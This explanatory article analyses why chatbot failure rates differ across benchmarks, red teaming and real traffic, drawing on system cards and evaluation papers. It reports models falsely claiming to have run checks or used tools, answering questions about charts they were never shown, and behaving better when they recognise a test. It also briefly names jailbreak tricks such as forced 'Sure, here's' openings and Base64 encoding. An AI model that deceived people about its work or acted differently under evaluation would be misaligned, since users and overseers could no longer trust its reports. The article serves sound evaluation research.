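# Why chatbot failure rates differ between benchmarks and everyday use, and why adversarial users find more failures

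## What a chatbot's failure rate counts

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue whatever a user writes. Their answers are mostly adequate but sometimes wrong. A chatbot may invent a court case, give instructions that its maker has forbidden, or say it has checked a calculation when it has not. Companies test for such failures before they release a model and monitor for them afterwards. Regulators, journalists and customers use the failure rates to judge how safe or reliable the model is.

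The same model can have very different failure rates. A company's internal test may give a rate many times higher or lower than the one ordinary users encounter, and people who try to make the chatbot fail see a higher rate than people who use it for recipes and homework. These differences don't necessarily mean that anyone measured badly. A failure rate is the number of cases in which the chatbot did something wrong divided by the number of cases counted, and someone has to decide what counts as a failure and which cases to include.

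Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate describes the model together with the procedure for drawing out harmful answers, the scoring rule, the assumptions about who is attacking and with what means, and the sampling method, not the model alone. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Five choices determine a chatbot's failure rate: what counts as a failure, the unit of count, the prompts (the messages users or testers send), the system under test, and the grader.

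### What counts as a failure, and in what unit

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, includes separate tests for three kinds of failure: false statements (hallucinations), answers that the company's safety policies forbid (disallowed content), and deception about the model's own work. In a coding task, for example, the model may report completing an action or a check that it never performed. A model can improve on one kind of failure and get worse on another, so a failure rate means very little unless the reader knows which kind it counts.

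Even one kind of failure can be counted in different ways. For false statements, OpenAI takes conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model's answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. An answer that corrects the flagged error but adds a new one counts as a failure only on the first measure.

Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the tester's definition. In a pilot programme of chatbot testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gave each chatbot a guardrail, a rule stating what it may tell the user and what it must withhold. The chatbot violates the rule if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. In one scenario, the chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. A chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would never leak an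 ending, so a tester who counted only leaks would record no failures. Under NIST's definition, each refusal to share permitted content would be a failure.

Then there is the unit. Take an invented log of four conversations, with twenty replies from the chatbot in all:

| Conversation | Replies | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for lentil soup | 2 | 0 |
| History homework | 12 | 1 (wrong date for a treaty) |
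| Spreadsheet repair | 5 | 1 (reports a test of the formula that it never ran) |
| Thank-you letter | 1 | 0 |

Two of the twenty replies failed, so the failure rate is 10% by message, but those failures affected two of the four conversations, so the rate is 50% by conversation. Both figures are correct, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. If both bad replies had come in the history homework conversation, the message rate would still be 10%, but the conversation rate would drop to 25%. The message rate can also be the higher of the two. If all twelve homework replies were wrong and everything else was right, the rates would be 60% by message and 25% by conversation. Counting by user gives another figure, since one person may hold a single conversation in a year and another several hundred.

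Published studies measure failure in different units. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues grade only the last reply in each sampled stretch of conversation. They report rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply, so a rate of 10 means one reply in ten thousand. OpenAI's system card includes a test of long simulated conversations about mental health, scored by the share of the chatbot's messages that follow policy. In its test against persistent attackers, the unit is a whole series of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Comparing these three figures directly would be misleading because each is based on a different unit.

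### Which prompts, which system, which grader

Most people ask a chatbot for help with ordinary tasks, so they rarely give it occasion to produce something like instructions for a weapon, whereas a test made up entirely of requests for weapons does so with every prompt. The prompt distribution is the kinds of prompt that occur in a test or in real use, and their proportions. It includes the conversation before the last message as well as that message's topic, because the same question can be harmless as an opening line but alarming after an hour of conversation about a grudge.

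Production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released chatbot, has its own distribution of prompts, and researchers seldom see all of it. Williams and colleagues drew on ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, traffic from employees and business accounts, requests that outside software sends directly to the model, work in OpenAI's coding tool, and conversations with attached files. They warn that their production rates best represent this filtered traffic. Every rate measured "in production" leaves out some conversations, so it helps to know which ones.

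The fourth choice is which safeguards to leave on during the test. The company behind a commercial chatbot adds system-level safeguards to the language model: filters that block certain requests or answers, monitors that watch for misuse, and standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI runs many of its tests without these safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour meets the company's standard. Its tests for deception also omit the standing instructions that its products use to discourage deception, but its tests for users under 18 keep the protections for that age group. The bare model's failure rate helps engineers decide what the filters must catch, while a parent or an employer needs the rate for the product with its safeguards on.

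*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the standing instructions, the permitted length of an answer and the "temperature" (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) as part of the system under test. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, the system also includes the surrounding software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and that software together.

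Finally, a grader, which can be a person, classifier or language model, decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Anthropic sorts graders by type. Program code that checks for a fixed result is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. Language models can grade large amounts of free-form text, but they may give different verdicts on different runs and must be checked against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. In an example Anthropic gives of a grading error, Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on booking a flight and found a loophole in the written policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the test as written scored this as a failure.

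Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criteria, meaning the verdict an ideal expert would reach, from the judge, the person or program that actually reaches one. Evaluators want to know the ideal expert's verdict, but they measure the judge's. The researchers add that a precise definition can still be meaningless. If an unsafe answer were defined as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", graders would agree perfectly, but the resulting failure rate would be worthless.

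The rate also depends on how strict the grader is, since, as Kaur points out, a judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher harm rate from the same set of answers. Researchers who want to compare two rates can at least use the same grader for both. The grader may still be wrong, but a change in grading won't be mistaken for a change in the model. Williams and colleagues finalized their grading instructions before release and applied the same instructions to real conversations afterwards. They describe their rates as the outputs of that procedure, which may be imperfect.

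### Three questions and three kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of grading the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional benchmark as a test set that researchers reuse so that results stay comparable between models. If two models answer the same thousand prompts under the same grader, the one with fewer failures did better on those prompts, but the result doesn't measure how often either model fails in everyday use. The paper recommends calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency", because "probability" encourages readers to apply the result to situations that nobody tested. Benchmarks remain popular for practical reasons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or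 resources, but notes that they cannot meet every objective.

Only users' real conversations can show directly how often they encounter failures. These conversations are private, so companies usually cannot share them with academics or independent researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. The best evidence on everyday failure rates therefore tends to stay with the companies that make the chatbots.

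Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. It tests whether anyone can produce a given failure at all. Much of it consists of jailbreaks, inputs meant to get a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues mention some crude ones, such as adding a line that tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", or rewriting the request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Red teamers traditionally reported what they had found and how. Increasingly they also report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. This resembles a benchmark's failure rate, but its denominator consists of attacks, sometimes many on one target, so it does not estimate how often a chatbot fails when someone asks about train times.

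The great strength of red teaming is that a single harmful answer, if testers can reproduce it, is strong evidence that the model is capable of giving it. Kaur argues that where harmful answers are rare, a long run of clean answers is almost no evidence that the model is incapable of giving a harmful one, because a model that could would also have given clean answers nearly every time.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) separates these questions by providing for model testing to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use. For the television chatbot, the model test was a short list of set questions, such as who Monica's love interests are in the series *Friends*. NIST told its red teamers to "break" the guardrail, either by extracting a plot twist or by getting the chatbot to hold back harmless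 information. Field testers had to find out about a series they might like to watch while avoiding spoilers. They were volunteers doing a staged task, so their conversations approximate production traffic but are not a sample of it. The same chatbot, under the same rule, could still have a different violation rate in each test without the results contradicting one another.

### Adversarial users and adversarially selected prompts

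Companies use the word "adversarial" for two different things. An adversarial user deliberately tries to make the chatbot fail, whether out of curiosity, out of malice or as paid work. An adversarially selected prompt is one that somebody put into a test because it made an earlier model fail, whether or not the prompt's author intended that.

Suppose a teenager hints to a chatbot that they don't want to be here any more, and the chatbot misses the hint and replies cheerfully. The company finds the conversation, removes the identifying details and adds it to a test set. The prompt is now adversarially selected, even though the teenager was not attacking anything. The "Challenging Prompts" that Williams and colleagues use for comparison are also prompts from real use that had previously led a model to misbehave, and the researchers call them "adversarially selected".

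OpenAI's system card uses "adversarial" in both senses and in broader ones. It applies the word to prompts that attacker programs wrote to jailbreak past models and to simulations of users in distress. It also applies it to cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI "adversarially" selected for being the hardest available, and to office tasks that it calls intentionally adversarial because the instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, though these tasks may not involve an attacker. The categories can overlap, as when a tester keeps an attacker's prompt because it worked.

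The two kinds of rate support different conclusions. A high failure rate on adversarially selected prompts shows that the model still struggles where its predecessors struggled, and this may affect people who aren't trying to make it fail. It is poor evidence about determined attackers, who read the answer, change their approach and try again, which fixed prompts don't test. Neither rate alone gives the frequency of failure across all users, which also depends on the share of traffic that comes from attackers and hard cases.

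### Why the gap can run either way

Benchmarks can overstate or understate how often a chatbot fails in everyday use. A benchmark full of hard cases, run on a bare model, tends to show more failures than everyday use does, and OpenAI warns of this for several of its tests. But a benchmark can also show too few failures, because it catches only those that its prompts provoke. Williams and colleagues observe that a new model may misbehave in a new way that no existing test covers, so its developers learn of it only after release. A test made of single questions will also miss problems that build up over a long conversation. And a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would with a real user, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

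Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety margin from engineering. They would treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, and add a margin for gaps in coverage and for conditions that differ from the test. This is sensible when the test's prompts resemble ordinary use. It cannot be a general rule about how often failures occur, because prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them may well give a rate far above the everyday one. Whether a particular benchmark's rate is higher or lower than the everyday rate depends on how its makers chose the prompts, what they left switched off, and which failures they looked for.

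## The arithmetic of mixed users, repeated attempts and rare failures

A chatbot's overall failure rate is an average over messages that differ greatly in how often they trip it up. Suppose an analyst sorts all the traffic into groups, so that each message falls into exactly one. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the messages, and the chatbot fails on a fraction pᵢ of them, the overall rate r is a weighted sum:

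r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot fails on 0.1% of ordinary messages and 5% of adversarial ones, and adversarial messages make up 2% of traffic. Out of 100,000 messages, 98,000 are ordinary and produce 98 failures, while the other 2,000 are adversarial and produce 100. The overall failure rate is 0.198%, and adversarial messages cause about half of the 198 failures.

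If a company builds a test set that is half ordinary and half adversarial prompts, the expected failure rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%, nearly thirteen times the rate in traffic, for the same chatbot and the same grader. A test set with no adversarial prompts underestimates the rate at 0.1%, about half the true figure. The traffic rate of 0.198% is an average that matches neither group's experience, since people who ask for recipes see a rate of 0.1% and people who try to break the chatbot see 5%.

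The overall rate can also rise while the model improves. If a new version fails on 0.08% of ordinary messages and 4% of adversarial ones, it is better for both groups. But if its release attracts curious attackers and raises their share of traffic from 2% to 5%, the overall rate rises to 0.276%. A company that tracked only the total would conclude the new model was worse.

### Reweighting a test result

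If a test has too many adversarial prompts but reports results for each group, an analyst can calculate the everyday failure rate by multiplying each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic and adding the results: 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%. Equivalently, the analyst can count each ordinary prompt 1.96 times (0.98 ÷ 0.5) and each adversarial prompt 0.04 times (0.02 ÷ 0.5). Pollsters make the same correction when a sample contains too many pensioners. The headline figure of 2.55% is not enough to calculate the everyday rate, because many pairs of group rates would produce it.

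Reweighting requires the true shares of adversarial and ordinary messages, which outsiders seldom have, though Meta measured them for its public chatbot BlenderBot 3. The overall rate is sensitive to these shares. In the example, it would be 0.149% if adversarial messages were 1% of traffic and 0.296% if they were 4%.

Reweighting also needs test prompts that are typical of their group. Suppose the adversarial half of the test contains only prompts that made an earlier model fail, while most real attackers paste in old tricks that work 1% of the time. The true overall rate is then 0.118%, and the reweighted estimate of 0.198% is too high by two thirds. More accurate traffic shares won't fix this, because the error is in the adversarial group's failure rate, p. Reweighting also can't account for a group that the test left out, such as very long conversations.

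Small samples cause a less obvious problem. With 500 ordinary prompts and a failure rate of 0.1%, the expected number of failures is 0.5, so the test will usually produce none or one. The reweighted rate is 0.1% with none and 0.296% with one. Ordinary messages account for half of the true total, and the test's estimate of that half depends on a single answer.

Yu and colleagues tried this kind of weighting on AIR 2024, a published benchmark whose prompts are sorted by the harms that regulations and company policies name. For each category, they multiplied the share of prompts that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, did not refuse by the category's share of real messages in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below is calculated from their inputs with their formula.

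| Category | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real messages | Implied unrefused requests per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper's table lists the larger result for violence and the smaller for sexual content, but its inputs and appendix support the order shown here. Sexual content has a slightly lower failure rate than violence on the benchmark, but it accounts for about six times as many unrefused requests in traffic because people ask for it more. The benchmark failure rate, averaged equally over the four categories, is about 10%, whereas the four weighted figures add up to about 1% of all messages.

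This calculation is only an illustration. WildChat's users are not a random sample of chatbot users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to refuse as real ones. I expect that assumption to fail for sexual content in particular, because much of the real traffic is presumably fiction that some companies allow.

Estimating the amount of harm also requires multiplying the failure rate by the number of users. In the same paper, Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios about American teenagers' mental health. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the threshold for a good answer 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about fourteen times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at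 3%. They present these figures as estimates of possible exposure, not as counts of harmed teenagers.

### The operational profile

Software engineers worked out the same idea decades before chatbots. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, called the list of weights an operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. Musa (1999) gave a profile for a telephone service that listed answered voice calls to customers without a pager (probability 0.18), the same calls unanswered (0.17), fax calls (0.15) and other operations, with probabilities that sum to 1. Testers who follow the profile spend most of their effort on the operations customers use most, so if a deadline cuts testing short, the neglected operations are the rare ones.

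Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the operational profile to chatbots. They define reliability as the probability that the model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, given a profile of those tasks. Their method applies the weights in layers, with Python and C++ weighted within coding, and coding and law weighted within everything the model does. A Python developer and the model's vendor can therefore each get a reliability figure for their own use from the same data. The method treats every task as an independent draw in a fresh chat with no memory, so it does not cover long conversations and agent work where one mistake leads to another.

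Operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs in the proportions expected in use and waits for failures, may not be the best way to improve software. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares it with debug testing. In debug testing, which includes red teaming, the tester looks for failures where experience suggests there are bugs.

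Unlike debug testing, operational testing gives an estimate of the failure rate. It also tends to find the most frequent failures first. Suppose a program has one fault that affects one message in a thousand, and ten faults that each affect one in a million. A tester who finds and repairs all ten rare faults prevents ten failures per million messages, while one who repairs only the common fault prevents a thousand. Debug testing can still do better when the testers' hunches are good. Frankl and colleagues modelled both methods mathematically and found cases that favour each, so neither is better in general.

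Practitioners of the time had stronger opinions. The Cleanroom method of software development largely dispensed with debug testing, and the testing author Boris Beizer attacked it for encouraging false confidence. The idea of giving up debug testing also deeply disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software. The two sides disagreed partly because they counted different things. Frankl and colleagues rank faults only by how often they cause failures and set aside the consequences. A chatbot company can't do that, because one set of working instructions for a weapon may matter more than a million wrong dates. It therefore has good reason to keep looking for failures that ordinary traffic would almost never reveal.

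### Repeated attempts

A person who wants a forbidden answer can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate per message, p, is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. The rate per message is still 1%, but the higher figures treat a whole series of attempts as the unit, rather than a single attempt.

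The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. But that chance differs between prompts, and how it differs matters a great deal. The table compares three invented chatbots, each with an average failure rate of 1% over all prompts. In one column, the user picks one prompt at random and sends it a hundred times. In the other, the user sends a hundred prompts, each drawn separately at random.

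| What lies behind the 1% average | One random prompt, sent 100 times | 100 random prompts, sent once each |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| One prompt in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 63% |
| One prompt in a hundred always fails, the rest never | 1% | 63% |

In the bottom row, repeating a prompt gains nothing, because a prompt that doesn't cause a failure the first time never will. The analysis by Frankl and colleagues assumes this kind of program, which always gives the same result for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they tend to lie somewhere between the top and bottom rows. A tester can't work out where from the average failure rate alone, and has to send the same prompts several times to see whether failures cluster on particular prompts.

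Real attackers rarely follow either pattern in the table. They adapt each message to the last refusal, so their chance of success changes with each attempt. Suppose an attacker starts at 1% and gains one percentage point with every try. After ten tries, the chance of at least one success is about 43%, compared with 9.6% for someone who keeps drawing at random from the same stock of prompts and stays at 1% per try. The improvement can also stop if the attacker runs out of ideas or the company suspends the account. Contest results broken down by number of attempts therefore reflect both learning and luck.

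### What repetition has revealed

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed a technique from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration to reveal faults quickly. The study gave four small or older models 90 prompts from the AIR benchmark, five for each of 18 kinds of risk. A shallow test collected three answers to each prompt, and a deep test collected up to a hundred. Another language model graded the answers.

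Two of the models looked almost equally safe in the shallow test. Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the deep test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences that matter in deployment.

The extra repeats alone don't explain the gap, because asking a question a hundred times instead of three makes the estimate more precise but does not raise the expected share of bad answers. Part of the gap comes from scoring. The shallow test gave half marks to an answer that failed to refuse a harmful request outright, while the deep test counted the same answer as a full failure. But applying the shallow test's marks to the deep test's answers still gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below their scores on the shallow test, so something besides scoring and the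 number of repeats must have differed between the two tests.

The study's evidence is stronger for the number of prompts that never produced a failure. This number fell for all four models when prompts were repeated, as the formula predicts when some prompts fail only occasionally. The gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS also depended on the definition of failure. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often when incoherent answers counted as failures, but 11 times as often when they didn't, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent answers, while most of Gemma's were missing refusals.

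Much stronger models also do worse when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, with 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When one success was enough, those five passed every family. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the related questions, their average fell to 85.8%.

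Some of that drop follows from multiplication alone. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time, so the lower score is not evidence of a separate weakness that the single-try score missed. It is a better guide for someone who wants to automate a task and leave it unattended, because they need every answer to be right. The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which was involved in 73% of the wrong answers and where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

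*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The score counts families of questions, so the model failed to get about one family in thirteen consistently right. Its failure rate per answer is much lower than Rojas's interpretation that about one easy question in thirteen still trips up the best model.

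Even the rate per answer doesn't carry over to everyday use, because the questions are adversarially selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a wrong answer look absurd. This selection excluded easy questions that every model always answered correctly, which presumably make up most of the easy questions people ask.

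For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Full Fact describes other weaknesses as recurring, such as presenting outdated figures as current or giving the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking again is a poor defence against these errors, because a chatbot that relies on an old figure one day may well rely on it the next. Where the answers did change, the cause may not have been chance, since a company could have updated its chatbot during the ten weeks.

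### Rare failures

A chatbot can pass a test without a single failure and still fail in everyday use. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from real traffic and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. The most the tester can say with 95% confidence is that the rate is below about 0.3%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately this 95% limit.

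If a chatbot handles a billion messages, a failure rate of 0.3% means three million failures, and even a rate of 0.001% means 10,000. A test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of catching a failure that rare, and a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate that high. Each trial also has to be a separate draw from the traffic. Sending ten prompts a hundred times each gives 1,000 trials but reveals very little about other prompts.

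Evaluators often know something relevant before a test begins, such as how an earlier version of the model behaved, and the method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues lets them include it. Because people disagree about how much such knowledge is worth, the method repeats the calculation for a set of starting assumptions and gives a range instead of a single figure. A wide range means that the result depends more on the assumptions than on the data.

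A different way out is to get more information from each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. Instead of recording only whether a query produced the bad behaviour, they estimate the probability that it would, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that draws a refusal nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. When each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

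1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A small test is unlikely to contain the worst queries that will appear after release, so the researchers forecast how high their probabilities will be.

The researchers first rank the test queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ranking shows how high the probability is for the worst 1% and the worst 0.1%. They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and similar events, suggests that plotting the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them should give a nearly straight line. The researchers fit this line to the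 ten highest scores and extend it. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write large numbers of queries asking for dangerous information, and ran them on several Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts from a small sample of the queries and checked them against a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were that close, but the average error was a factor of about fifty, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold.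 It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. An underestimate may lead a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that found no failures and can't show whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in a billion. The experiments also showed that the chance of at least one failure across many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to cause one, so testing prompts one at a time can understate the risk.

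The method has been tried only on simulated deployments up to a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating a thousand times further than that. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from refusals. A company can roughly match its test queries to deployment by sampling its own recent traffic, at least until people find new uses for the chatbot. Sampling doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the new model, because they will send prompts that no earlier traffic contains.

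## Fixed test sets and the rates they report

OpenAI's internal tests for forbidden answers mostly follow one procedure. The company keeps a set of conversations for each of its content policies, such as those on hate, self-harm or extremism. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, without system-level safeguards, and a language model checks that reply against the policy. The published score is the share of replies that pass, so a score of 0.95 means a failure rate of 5%.

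For an August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests with the models at their lowest reasoning settings, because those settings account for the vast majority of usage. Choices like this bring the tests closer to everyday use, but the company's choice of conversations makes them less like it.

### From Standard evaluations to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two sets of prompts for disallowed content. The older "Standard" set had become saturated, meaning that recent models passed almost all of it and it no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the last. OpenAI built a second set, the Production Benchmarks, from longer conversations in several languages, and made it harder so that models would still fail some of it. It planned to stop publishing the older set.

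OpenAI soon described the new set more carefully. In August 2025 it called the conversations "representative of production data". In the card for GPT-5.1, it called them representative of challenging examples from production data. It said the set was built around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI built its tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania in the same way. By March 2026, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the tests had "Challenging Prompts" in their name. OpenAI repeats the warning about error rates in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026.

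Removing easy prompts raises the failure rate, as adding adversarial ones does. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the testers remove 800 that every model handles safely, the rate rises from 2% to 10%. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed examples from StrongReject, a published test that wraps forbidden requests in known jailbreaks. The removed examples were those on which all of OpenAI's models, including the older GPT-4o, had been consistently safe.

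Failure rates on fixed test sets can be much higher than in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 5.2% of the hard prompts about sexual content. OpenAI also replayed past conversations to forecast the rate in real traffic, which came to 0.07%.

Comparing scores from different cards is also risky. GPT-5.1 Thinking failed on 7.0% of the prompts in the violence category in the December 2025 card, and on 20.0% in the July 2026 card, which renamed the category gore. OpenAI says that only the name changed, not the underlying evaluation. But it also warns that its graders, datasets and other details change over time, and that its tables use the latest versions of older models. Any of these could explain why the rate nearly tripled.

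Some of the sets seem to be small. All seven gore scores in the GPT-5.6 card are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a set of 65 prompts. If so, GPT-5.5 failed on 13 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. OpenAI names gore as the one category where the new models did not perform similarly to earlier ones, but the six-prompt difference between these two models could be chance. The evidence of a real difference is stronger for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, which would have failed on 26 and 27 prompts.

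### The GPT-5.2 deception table

The deception rates in the GPT-5.2 system card depend heavily on the prompts. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts typical of traffic that had elicited deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
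| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The traffic figures come from pre-release trials in which some real users received the new model. An automated monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged problems such as invented citations, false claims of having used a tool, and answers that were more confident than the reasoning behind them.

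For the missing-image test, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a published benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and recorded whether the model tried to answer anyway. A good answer points out that the chart is missing, but some prompts included an instruction that rules this out, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritized the formatting instruction over admitting that it couldn't answer.

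This explains only part of the increase. Strict rules barely changed GPT-5.1's rate but added about 35 percentage points to GPT-5.2's. Under lenient rules, GPT-5.2's rate was still 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's, so it was also more likely to answer questions about a chart it had never been shown.

OpenAI's explanation for the coding result is that in some tasks the request did not match the existing code, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. The company calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. If that is right, the test counted some honest but unwanted work as deception. OpenAI does not give the rate without those tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the increase those tasks caused.

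No fixed factor converts these test results into everyday rates. GPT-5.1's deception rate on the strict missing-image test was about 4.5 times its rate in everyday traffic. The same ratio would have predicted deception in about 20% of GPT-5.2's everyday answers, but the monitor found it in 1.6%.

### How a test can get the direction wrong

Results on the missing-image test got worse while everyday deception fell, which can both happen if such prompts are rare. If one message in 10,000 asked for a bare number about a missing chart, the increase from 34.3% to 88.8% would add about 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. Such messages would have to make up about 11% of traffic for the increase to cancel a fall of 6.1 points.

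The previous release shows the opposite error. OpenAI reported deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's production answers, and the later card gives 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Yet the rate on the impossible coding tasks barely changed (17% to 17.6%), and the rate on the broken-tool test fell slightly (11% to 9.4%). Changes in the monitor or in the conversations sampled may explain part of the increase in production. But GPT-5.1 had also started using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources, which OpenAI classes as deceptive and which neither test was designed to catch. The rate on the missing-image test did rise along with the production rate, from 9% to 34%, but the two moved in opposite directions in the next release.

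A test can also favour one model because of where the prompts came from. Imagine two chatbots that each fail on 1% of users' messages. A message that makes a chatbot fail once makes it fail every time, and the two chatbots' failures are unrelated. If a company builds a test from messages the first chatbot failed on, the first will fail on the whole test and the second on about 1% of it. The second will look a hundred times safer, although users would see the same failure rate from both. A test built from the second chatbot's failures would reverse the ranking.

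Something similar affects OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test. Attacker programs wrote its prompts to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected. GPT-6 Astra's lead over them on this test comes partly from real improvement and partly from the fact that the prompts weren't written to break it.

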